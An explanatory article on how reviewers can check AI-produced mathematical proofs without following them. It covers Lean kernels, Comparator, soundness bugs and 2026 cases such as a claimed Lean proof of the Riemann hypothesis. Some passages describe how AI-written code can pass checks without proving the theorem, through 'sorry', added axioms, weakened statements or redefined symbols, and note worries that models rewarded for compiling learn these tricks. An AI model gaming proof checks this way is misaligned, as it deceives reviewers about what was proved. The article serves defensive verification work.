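# Using AI to simplify, explain and audit mathematical proofs that the reviewer does not fully understand

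## What a reviewer can and cannot know about a proof they do not follow

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted assumptions to a new statement, the theorem. Mathematicians have mostly trusted a new proof because other mathematicians read it and found no gap. Now, if a proof is written in a sufficiently exact language, a computer can check every step, even if nobody has read it. AI systems have begun to produce such proofs, some for famous open problems and some far too long for any person to read. A journal editor, a cryptographer or a mathematician from a neighbouring field may therefore have to rely on a proof without following it. They can establish some facts about the proof almost beyond doubt, but for others they have to rely on claims made by other people or, often, by another AI system.

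### One theorem, two proofs

One small theorem is that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is an odd whole number. For example, n² − 1 is 8 when n = 3, 24 when n = 5, and 48 when n = 7. A written proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers, takes three lines.

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is a multiple of 2 and 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

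A proof leaves the reader to fill in some steps, such as multiplying out (2k + 1)² or recalling that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Research papers leave out far more, and a gap in a step that the author thought too obvious to write down is hard to spot.

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's goodwill. It is a proof in a language so precise that a program can check every step. In the language Lean the same argument looks like this:

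```lean
import Mathlib

theorem eight_dvd (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  exact ⟨m, by linear_combination 4 * hm⟩
```

The line that begins with `theorem` states that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is an odd integer. In its notation, ℤ is the set of integers, h labels the assumption that n is odd, and the upright bar means "divides". The three lines below it are the proof. The first uses the assumption that n is odd to get a number k with n = 2k + 1. The second uses a library result that k(k + 1) is always even to get a number m with k(k + 1) = m + m. The third supplies m as the number for which n² − 1 = 8m, and Lean checks the algebra.

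The formal statement is the theorem as written in the formal language, together with all the definitions it depends on. For example, `Odd` is defined elsewhere to mean that n equals twice some integer plus one, and with a different definition the same line of code would mean something different. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who started the Lean project in 2013, introduces newcomers to Lean with the definition of an odd number, then a statement, then a proof that works and one that does not.

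### Lean and its vocabulary

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it appeals to mathematicians because it spares them much of the repeated checking by hand. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, mentions that people used older assistants to formalise the four colour theorem (in Rocq) and the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres (in HOL Light and Isabelle). Both projects took experts a great deal of work, but AI has sharply reduced the work such projects require.

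A proof assistant has a kernel, a small program that checks whether each step of a proof is valid. Mistakes in the rest of the software don't make the kernel accept an invalid proof. In the example, the command `linear_combination` works out an algebraic derivation and passes it to the kernel, which rejects it if it is faulty. Jiang and colleagues note that this is why such commands can be untrusted programs. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

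Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. The fact about k(k + 1) comes from Mathlib and serves as a lemma, an intermediate result used to prove the main theorem. A large proof has thousands of lemmas, and a dependency graph shows which lemmas and definitions each part of the proof uses. The proof ultimately rests on axioms, the assumptions that a formal proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, the first makes two statements equal if they imply each other, the second lets one pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets one treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together. A reviewer has reason to ask about any other axiom, since an author could in principle add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

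Autoformalisation uses AI to translate written mathematics into a formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a large example, in which Claude, the company's AI system, worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof took 129 pages. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a translated statement can compile, and even have a valid proof, while meaning something different from its source. Informalisation uses AI to translate a formal proof into prose, which a kernel cannot check.

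### Three questions about one proof

When people ask whether a proof is "correct", they often mean to ask whether the theorem is true, whether this particular argument for it is right, or whether anyone understands why it works. The theorem about n² − 1 is simple enough to show how these three questions differ.

Suppose a student argues that, for odd n, n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 because it is the product of two even numbers, n − 1 and n + 1. The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong because the product of two even numbers is only guaranteed to be a multiple of 4. For example, 2 × 6 = 12. The student also needed the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4.

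One proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n checks four cases. An odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8. The squares of those remainders are 1, 9, 25 and 49, which each leave a remainder of 1, so subtracting 1 gives a multiple of 8. The proof is complete and correct, but a reader can confirm all four cases and still have no idea why they come out the same. That hardly matters with four cases, but when a computer checks four million, confirmation without an explanation might be all that anyone has.

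A mathematician can also understand why a theorem is true and still write an incorrect proof of it. For example, she may have seen the point about neighbouring numbers but write 4k(k − 1) instead of 4k(k + 1). That slip is easy to fix, but in a long proof an equally small one can invalidate every later step that depends on it.

A correct argument guarantees that the statement it proves is true, so when a proof assistant's kernel accepts a formal proof, it establishes both that the argument is correct and that the statement is true, even if nobody understands the proof. This applies only to the formal statement and the formal argument. According to Jiang and colleagues, acceptance by the kernel shows that one exact statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and library. It does not show that the statement captures the problem people had in mind, or that the result is new or important.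 When a written proof accompanies the formal one, checking the formal proof may leave the written argument untested, since the two can take different routes.

The value of such a check to a reviewer is open to some argument. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's picture of a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic. He believes results that have passed through Lean, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority, and holds that he does not *know* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. The distinction is fair, but the authority is unusual because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the kernel, whereas a reviewer who trusts an expert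 cannot rerun the expert's judgement. Rerunning the kernel still does not give the reviewer what Friedman wants, a reason that they could explain to somebody else.

### Two cases from 2026

The Riemann hypothesis (RH), posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function of complex numbers, the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) makes the corresponding claim for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Alpöge–Claude proof of both, which he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates is more than people have ever written in the language. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification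 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules, or separate files of code, which lead to five main theorems and use only Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge published only the code, with no accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The formal statement of RH is older than the proof, and Claude had no part in writing it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct, and left the explanation of the new ideas to later mathematicians. This answers the first two questions but leaves the third largely open. Williams thinks the proof is still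 too long, broad and rough for anyone to say what it offers other areas of mathematics.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is almost the reverse case, with many papers but formal proofs for only some of them. The results came from an internal model that was not public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and provides Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Published counts of the release differ because they count different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives 722 manuscripts for 372 problems, or nearly two papers per problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives 372 as the number of groups into which OpenAI sorted the papers, and adds that the company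 had given the model about 4,000 problems. A group is not always a full solution, since Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes 372 results that either resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one, almost all of them from a single AI agent and a single prompt. Torres takes the figure of 377 from *Quanta Magazine*. It also counts results and not papers, and it is unclear why it is five higher. Williams speaks of 706 significant results, which is probably a count of manuscripts too because it is so close to 722. Each paper names "OpenAI" as its author, so a puzzled reader has no individual mathematician to write to. The company withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error.

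### Which tasks end in something a machine can verify

In either case, a reviewer can give an AI system several tasks. Some produce a formal object, which a kernel can check, and others produce prose.

| Task | What a machine can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check a formal proof | Every step, by running the kernel | Whether the formal statement means what the reviewer thinks it means |
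| Check a written proof | Some of the errors reported, for instance by a counterexample | Whether other errors remain |
| Shorten a proof | That a shorter formal proof still proves the same formal statement | Whether the shorter version is easier to understand |
| Summarise a proof | Very little | Whether the summary is faithful and leaves out nothing that matters |
| Answer questions about a proof | Which lemmas a step uses, from the dependency graph | Why the step is there and what the idea behind it is |
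| Find applications | A formal proof of the new result | Whether the result is new, or of use to anyone |

A reviewer can check an objection to a written proof more easily than a report that the proof has no faults. An AI system that objects to the student's argument above can give the counterexample 2 × 6 = 12, and the reviewer can confirm that 8 does not divide 12 without understanding anything else on the page. If the system finds no fault, it has no similar evidence for the reviewer to check. When a checker passes a proof or an explanation that contains an error, the mistake is called a false acceptance. For someone who does not follow the proof, this is worse than a false alarm, which at least sends a person back to look at the step in question.

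Another difficulty is that a summary or answer can be true and still misreport the proof. Suppose an AI system describes the Lean proof above as a check of the four possible remainders on division by 8. Such a proof exists, and every sentence of the description could be mathematically correct, but it describes a different proof. A translation, summary or answer is faithful if it accurately reports the content of the proof. A reviewer who knows the subject but has not read the proof will find it hard to notice an unfaithful description, because nothing in the text will seem wrong.

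A reviewer can ask a second AI system to grade the first one's prose, and researchers have trained models for related tasks. FormalAlign, for example, scores how well a formal statement agrees with its written source. Jiang and colleagues say such a score may save reviewers time, but they do not accept it as proof that the statement and its source mean the same thing. They treat language models' criticisms and scores in general as weaker evidence than a kernel's check.

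A reviewer who does not follow a proof can still know that an application of the theorem is correct, but may not know whether it is useful. For example, the theorem that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n implies that the squares of any two odd numbers differ by a multiple of 8, because a² − b² is the difference between a² − 1 and b² − 1. An AI system could propose this corollary and prove it in Lean, and a reviewer could rely on it without having read either proof. The reviewer would have to ask people who work with odd squares whether they had a use for it.

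## Checking a formal proof without reading it

The phrase "checked in Lean" covers anything from a file that compiled once on its author's laptop to a proof that half a dozen independent programs have accepted. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an early champion of Lean, gives four questions to ask before relying on the phrase, above all when an AI system wrote the code:

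1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes every file without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it get past the kernel through a bug?

A reviewer can answer all four questions without following the proof. Programs do nearly all the work of compiling the code, establishing which statement it proves and testing whether the proof is valid. People have to read the statement to decide whether it matches the intended claim.

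The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for malicious proofs, which mislead the user or exploit a bug, than for honest ones, which may contain mistakes. As a precaution, it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. Joachim Breitner, who develops checking programs for Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Still, the stricter checks take only computing time, so there is little reason to skip them.

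### What the formal statement says

Buzzard's first example is a piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false. It compiles anyway, because at that stage Lean only checks that the statement makes sense.

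That slip would do little harm, since nobody could find a valid proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too weak is worse. Suppose the earlier theorem about n² − 1 had mistakenly assumed that n was both odd and even. No such number exists, so any statement about all such numbers is true, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof that 8 divides n² − 1 and also a proof that 8 divides n² − 2.

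A mathematician who knows Lean can usually judge a short statement at a glance, but the statement may rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Many of these come from Mathlib, in which Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Buzzard considers Mathlib trustworthy because human experts check what goes into it. If Mathlib lacks a definition, somebody has to write it and a reviewer has to read it. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

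The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because its formal version has a proof. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof by its AI system. According to the Xena Project post, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

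This argument is better than it may sound, because the theorem claims that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The argument is weaker against a definition that is too broad, since a list with a spurious entry can still contain every finite simple group. A reviewer should therefore look hardest for definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

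### When the code proves some other theorem

A formal statement can be correct without being the main theorem of the accompanying paper. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with such code at 290, and reports that for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In some of these cases it states and proves intermediate results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete and included what it had.

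One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The conjecture concerns local rings, which describe a geometric shape near a single point, and a number called the multiplicity, which measures how badly the shape behaves there. Roughly, it says that the multiplicity cannot go down when a local ring is extended to a larger one in a well-behaved way (a "flat" extension). The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the full conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a kernel had accepted a proof of Lech's conjecture. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same mismatch in OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture that links topology with higher category theory.

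The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. This is consistent with the expectation that formal proofs catch such errors, though three papers is a small sample. Buzzard says that nobody has yet worked through all four questions for many papers in the release, and that he has no reason to expect failures when somebody does.

Overclaiming of this kind can happen without a rushed release. The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, yet Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that thirteen statements on the pages had gone beyond what the files proved. The kernels could not have caught this, because they don't check the pages. Someone who reads Lean has to compare the formal theorem with the sentence that describes it, which they can do without understanding the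 proof.

### Reading the statement of RH and GRH

Two of the 175,187 files in the Alpöge–Claude proof contain its entire claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. One file defines four statements, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. It removes each clause in turn and uses Lean to prove what goes wrong without it.

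Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis as follows: if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement has to exclude negative even numbers because the zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is not about them.

The statement excludes 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, while the zeta function has no value at 1, where it grows without limit. Mathlib's definition involves a division by zero there, which Lean sets to 0, and the resulting value of "ζ(1)" is about −0.977. The first formal statement, by David Loeffler, did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If that invented value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.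 Because it is not 0, excluding 1 makes no difference, and Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent.

Experts had reviewed Mathlib's statement of RH before anyone had a proof. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the proof, so they deserve a closer look. The central one is that for every Dirichlet character χ and every s whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1, if L(s, χ) = 0 then the real part of s is ½. An example with small numbers shows why it leaves out zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

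A Dirichlet character modulo N assigns a complex number χ(n) to each whole number n. Its values repeat every N steps, it satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), and χ(n) is 0 exactly when n shares a factor with N. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its L-function is the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and it also equals a product with one factor for each prime p:

> L(s, χ) = product over all primes p of 1 / (1 − χ(p)p⁻ˢ)

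The function extends to other values of s in the same way as the zeta function.

The only nontrivial character modulo 3 is χ₃. χ₃(n) equals 1 if n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, −1 if n leaves remainder 2, and 0 if 3 divides n. The character χ₆ modulo 6 has the same values for odd n and is 0 for even n. Mathematicians say that χ₃ induces χ₆. For instance, χ₆(5) = χ₃(5) = −1, but χ₆(2) = 0 although χ₃(2) = −1.

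The change affects only the prime 2. In the product for χ₃, the factor for 2 is 1/(1 + 2⁻ˢ), because χ₃(2) = −1. In the product for χ₆ that factor is 1. All the other factors agree, so

> L(s, χ₆) = (1 + 2⁻ˢ) · L(s, χ₃).

L(s, χ₆) is therefore zero wherever 2⁻ˢ = −1. If s = σ + it, with σ and t real, the absolute value of 2⁻ˢ is 2 to the power −σ, which equals 1 only if σ = 0. On the line σ = 0, 2⁻ˢ moves around the unit circle as t grows, and it reaches −1 when t ln 2 equals π, 3π, 5π and so on. The first two of these zeros above the real axis are at t = π/ln 2, or about 4.53, and t = 3π/ln 2, or about 13.60.

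These are genuine zeros with real part 0, not ½, so the statement would have been false if it had included the line where the real part is 0. Restricting it to primitive characters, which are not induced by any character of smaller modulus, would remove the zeros at heights 4.53 and 13.60 but not quite every zero on the line. For example, the character modulo 5 with the values 1, −1, −1, 1 at 1, 2, 3, 4 is primitive, and its L-function is zero at s = 0. The release also includes a version of the statement for primitive characters, which needs the strict inequality for this reason.

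Restricting the statement to zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 does not weaken it either, because classical theorems show that L-functions have no zeros with real part 1 or more and account for all the zeros with real part 0 or less. The formal statement is the one number theorists normally make, though some authors use "GRH" for a claim about a wider range of L-functions.

A theorem's statement can also change its meaning while its text stays the same, because Mathlib defines the terms it uses. The shortened version of the proof, released five days later, states the theorem in the same text but uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower-level ones differed, and said he had not formally checked that the two were equivalent. A reviewer should record the version of Mathlib as well as the text of the theorem.

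### Compiling the code

When a project compiles, Lean has processed every file and found no errors. This rules out many ordinary mistakes, such as citing a lemma that does not exist or making an algebraic step that fails. Compiling a large proof can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because unknown code can in theory delete files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not say anything about its work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

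Code can compile without proving the theorem. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman et al., 2026) describes a checking service that Axiom runs and lists common ways this happens with AI-generated code. The code may contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which produces only a warning. It may also add an axiom, or prove a weaker version of the theorem under the same name. Xin and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for proofs that merely compile will teach it these tricks.

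Whether a file compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the latest release, though the mathematics in them was as sound as before.

### Matching the proof to the statement

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any that the author has added. It also reveals whether the proof contains `sorry`, a placeholder that counts as an axiom. The list should include nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, but which of the three it includes can change harmlessly between releases. Artificial Wasteland has a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two of them in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a library fact by a different route.

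A theorem can be misleading even when its axiom list is clean. Jason Rute (2025) gives a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*. The first line redefines the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the second "proves" that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The code compiles with a clean axiom list and passes kernel replay, in which a separate program sends every compiled definition and proof through the kernel again. If the user asks Lean to display the theorem, it displays 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has made no mistake, because it checks the definition behind "+" and never uses the symbol itself.

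A tool called Comparator closes this gap by having the reviewer provide the statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reviewer supplies a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the author's code serves as the solution file. The reviewer also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. Comparator then checks whether the theorem, including its underlying definitions, is the same in both files, and runs the proof through the kernel. It handles the author's code in a sandbox so that the code cannot interfere with the test. In Rute's example, a challenge file with the ordinary plus sign would not match the solution. The Lean manual calls Comparator the gold standard and recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, which by the manual's definition includes all unreviewed AI output.

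Xin and colleagues compared Comparator with their own checker, verify_proof, on 1,000 requests from their service. A typical request took about one second with verify_proof and 96 seconds with Comparator, which also failed to finish 62 requests within ten minutes. Both gave the same result on the other 938, accepting 58 and rejecting 880. Verify_proof is faster because it relies on each item in the file having already been through the kernel, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could build a false proof to exploit this. Verify_proof suits a company that screens millions of attempts by its own models, but a reviewer checking a single important theorem from an outside source would do better to wait for Comparator.

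None of these tools can check whether the challenge file correctly states the intended theorem. The reviewer still has to read that file and the definitions it depends on, but not the rest of the project. If the file uses only Mathlib's definitions, as it does for RH, this may be a page or less.

### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean had few soundness bugs for many years, but in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them.

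On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean and nanoda, a separately written kernel, both accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

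Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the fault to the way Lean's kernel handles types that contain themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates the definition of such a type into a simpler one. In certain cases, the translation dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, and a nonsensical expression in that part led to a contradiction. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault because other software checks the same expression and rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Triggering the fault required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

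Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed the bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but the copy that accepted Kumar's proof was older. The bad expression was in a part of the definition that Lean's kernel did not check, and it had a form that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still a good safeguard, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date.

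Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that kernels like Lean's do too much, and that the added complexity causes the bugs. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares a second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and won't start when the first one breaks down. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

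Paulson wrote this on 30 July. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection by showing that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses, although these bugs were found by looking for them, not through false theorems that somebody had put forward. Paulson's point about complexity stands, and Lean's developers seem to agree, since they have begun to simplify the kernel's logic.

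### Checkers that come with a proof

Lean's developers also responded by adding more checkers. Lean now includes four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for kernels, had 36 checkers by December 2026. More checkers make a false proof less likely to get past them all, but they may share a weakness. Lean4lean, for example, also had the Collatz bug, because its author had modelled the affected part on the official kernel.

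Breitner wanted a checker that could not have such a bug. His first attempt justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It worked on a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, has one general proof that covers every run. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a world of sets in which all of them hold (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). No such world can contain a contradiction, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

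Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The program checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. The proof covers the program as written in Lean, but the compiler that turns this code into a runnable program could introduce an error. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler error would now go unnoticed only if it affected two unrelated compilers in the same way.

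### The checks on the Alpöge–Claude proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published most of his results on the day of the release.

| Check | Result by the evening of 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 supporting files identical |
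| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Run nanoda on the whole proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| Run con-leche on the whole proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Run lean4lean on each module | All accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Match the five theorems to a separate challenge file | All five match |

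The comparison with the official Mathlib protects against a doctored copy that might define RH differently. Nanoda and con-leche worked on a 62-gigabyte export of the proof, a file that lists its definitions and steps as plain data and contains no executable code.

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer build of con-leche accepted it. Lean's own kernel uses only one thread, so it was still checking the export when Sutherland posted his table. It had finished by the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities included it among the checkers that had accepted the export.

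In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports separate checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. He compiled the code, listed the axioms and replayed every module, with the same results. In his run, nanoda rechecked 1,484,729 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) without an error. Con-leche had counted 1,468,418 in Sutherland's run, about 1% fewer, which may only reflect how the two programs group related items. Rubinstein also scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

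In their joint statement of 21 November, the communities answered yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. To check the theorem's statement, volunteers wrote a file that states RH and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that theorem.

Claude produced the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If these were the only checks, Anthropic's AI would have tested its own work. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, and people other than Sutherland and Rubinstein repeated the main steps. Sutherland published the export and his logs, so others can recheck the export with con-leche, which takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and under four minutes on 64 threads.

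### What could still be wrong

A flaw in Lean's logic itself remains possible, and it would affect every kernel that implements that logic correctly. Lean uses type theory, whereas most mathematicians regard set theory as the foundation of their subject. Hales, who has worked on formal proof for decades, finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate each kind of theory into the other. Translating type theory into set theory requires assuming that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a more exact connection: a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers can be proved in Lean exactly when it can be proved in standard set theory with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

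Mathematicians can express RH in those terms, so a valid Lean proof of RH guarantees a proof in that set theory. To conclude that RH is true, they need to assume only that the theory is consistent, not that inaccessible cardinals exist. If RH were false, a finite calculation could confirm it, and the theory could reproduce that calculation as a proof that RH is false. If the theory also proved RH, it would contradict itself. Con-leche's correctness proof depends on a similar assumption, which few mathematicians doubt.

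Relying on con-leche is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked its correctness proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty correctness proof. This would matter only if con-leche also had a bug that made it accept a proof of a false theorem, and the other kernels accepted that proof too.

The software around the kernel is a more practical worry. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracted pieces of text. Marc Ilunga and his colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits used it to make Lean's editor show the blue marks of a checked theorem next to a tiny, absurd proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, but it affected every stable release up to 4.33.1, the version in which the Alpöge–Claude proof compiles. A reviewer who relied on the editor's marks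 would have had reason to worry, but nanoda and con-leche read the export without running any of the proof's own code.

Size may soon be a bigger problem than bugs. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current method of exporting a proof and rechecking it with outside kernels will not work at that scale. His team is working on smaller export files and checkers that recheck only the parts that have changed.

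## Using AI to find errors in a written proof

Most new mathematics comes without a formal proof. An editor who receives such a paper can ask an AI system to referee it by reading the argument and reporting any step that fails. The editor gets a list of objections in prose, and needs to know how often the system misses a real error and how often it reports one that isn't there.

### How an AI system referees a proof

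The simplest method is to give a language model the whole text and ask for mistakes. A more careful one splits the proof into claims and checks each against what comes before it. Here is a faulty proof that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a positive whole number:

> n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² + 4n². This factorises as (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2). Both factors are greater than 1, so n⁴ + 4 is not prime.

| Claim | Check | Result |
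|---|---|---|
| n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² + 4n² | Substitute n = 1 | False: 5 on the left, 13 on the right |
| n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2) | Multiply out | True, but it does not follow from the first claim |
| Both factors are greater than 1 | Substitute n = 1 | False: the second factor is 1 |
| n⁴ + 4 is not prime | Substitute n = 1 | False: 5 is prime |

A useful referee's report separates slips from errors in the theorem. The first error here is a slip, because the factorisation follows once the plus sign before 4n² is changed to a minus. The other is more serious because the theorem is false when n = 1, so the author has to restrict it to n ≥ 2.

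*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the other blocks used in its argument are correct. No block may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments. Short blocks help because language models tend to do worse as the text gets longer. Finally, the model decides which of the objections are serious enough to fail the proof.

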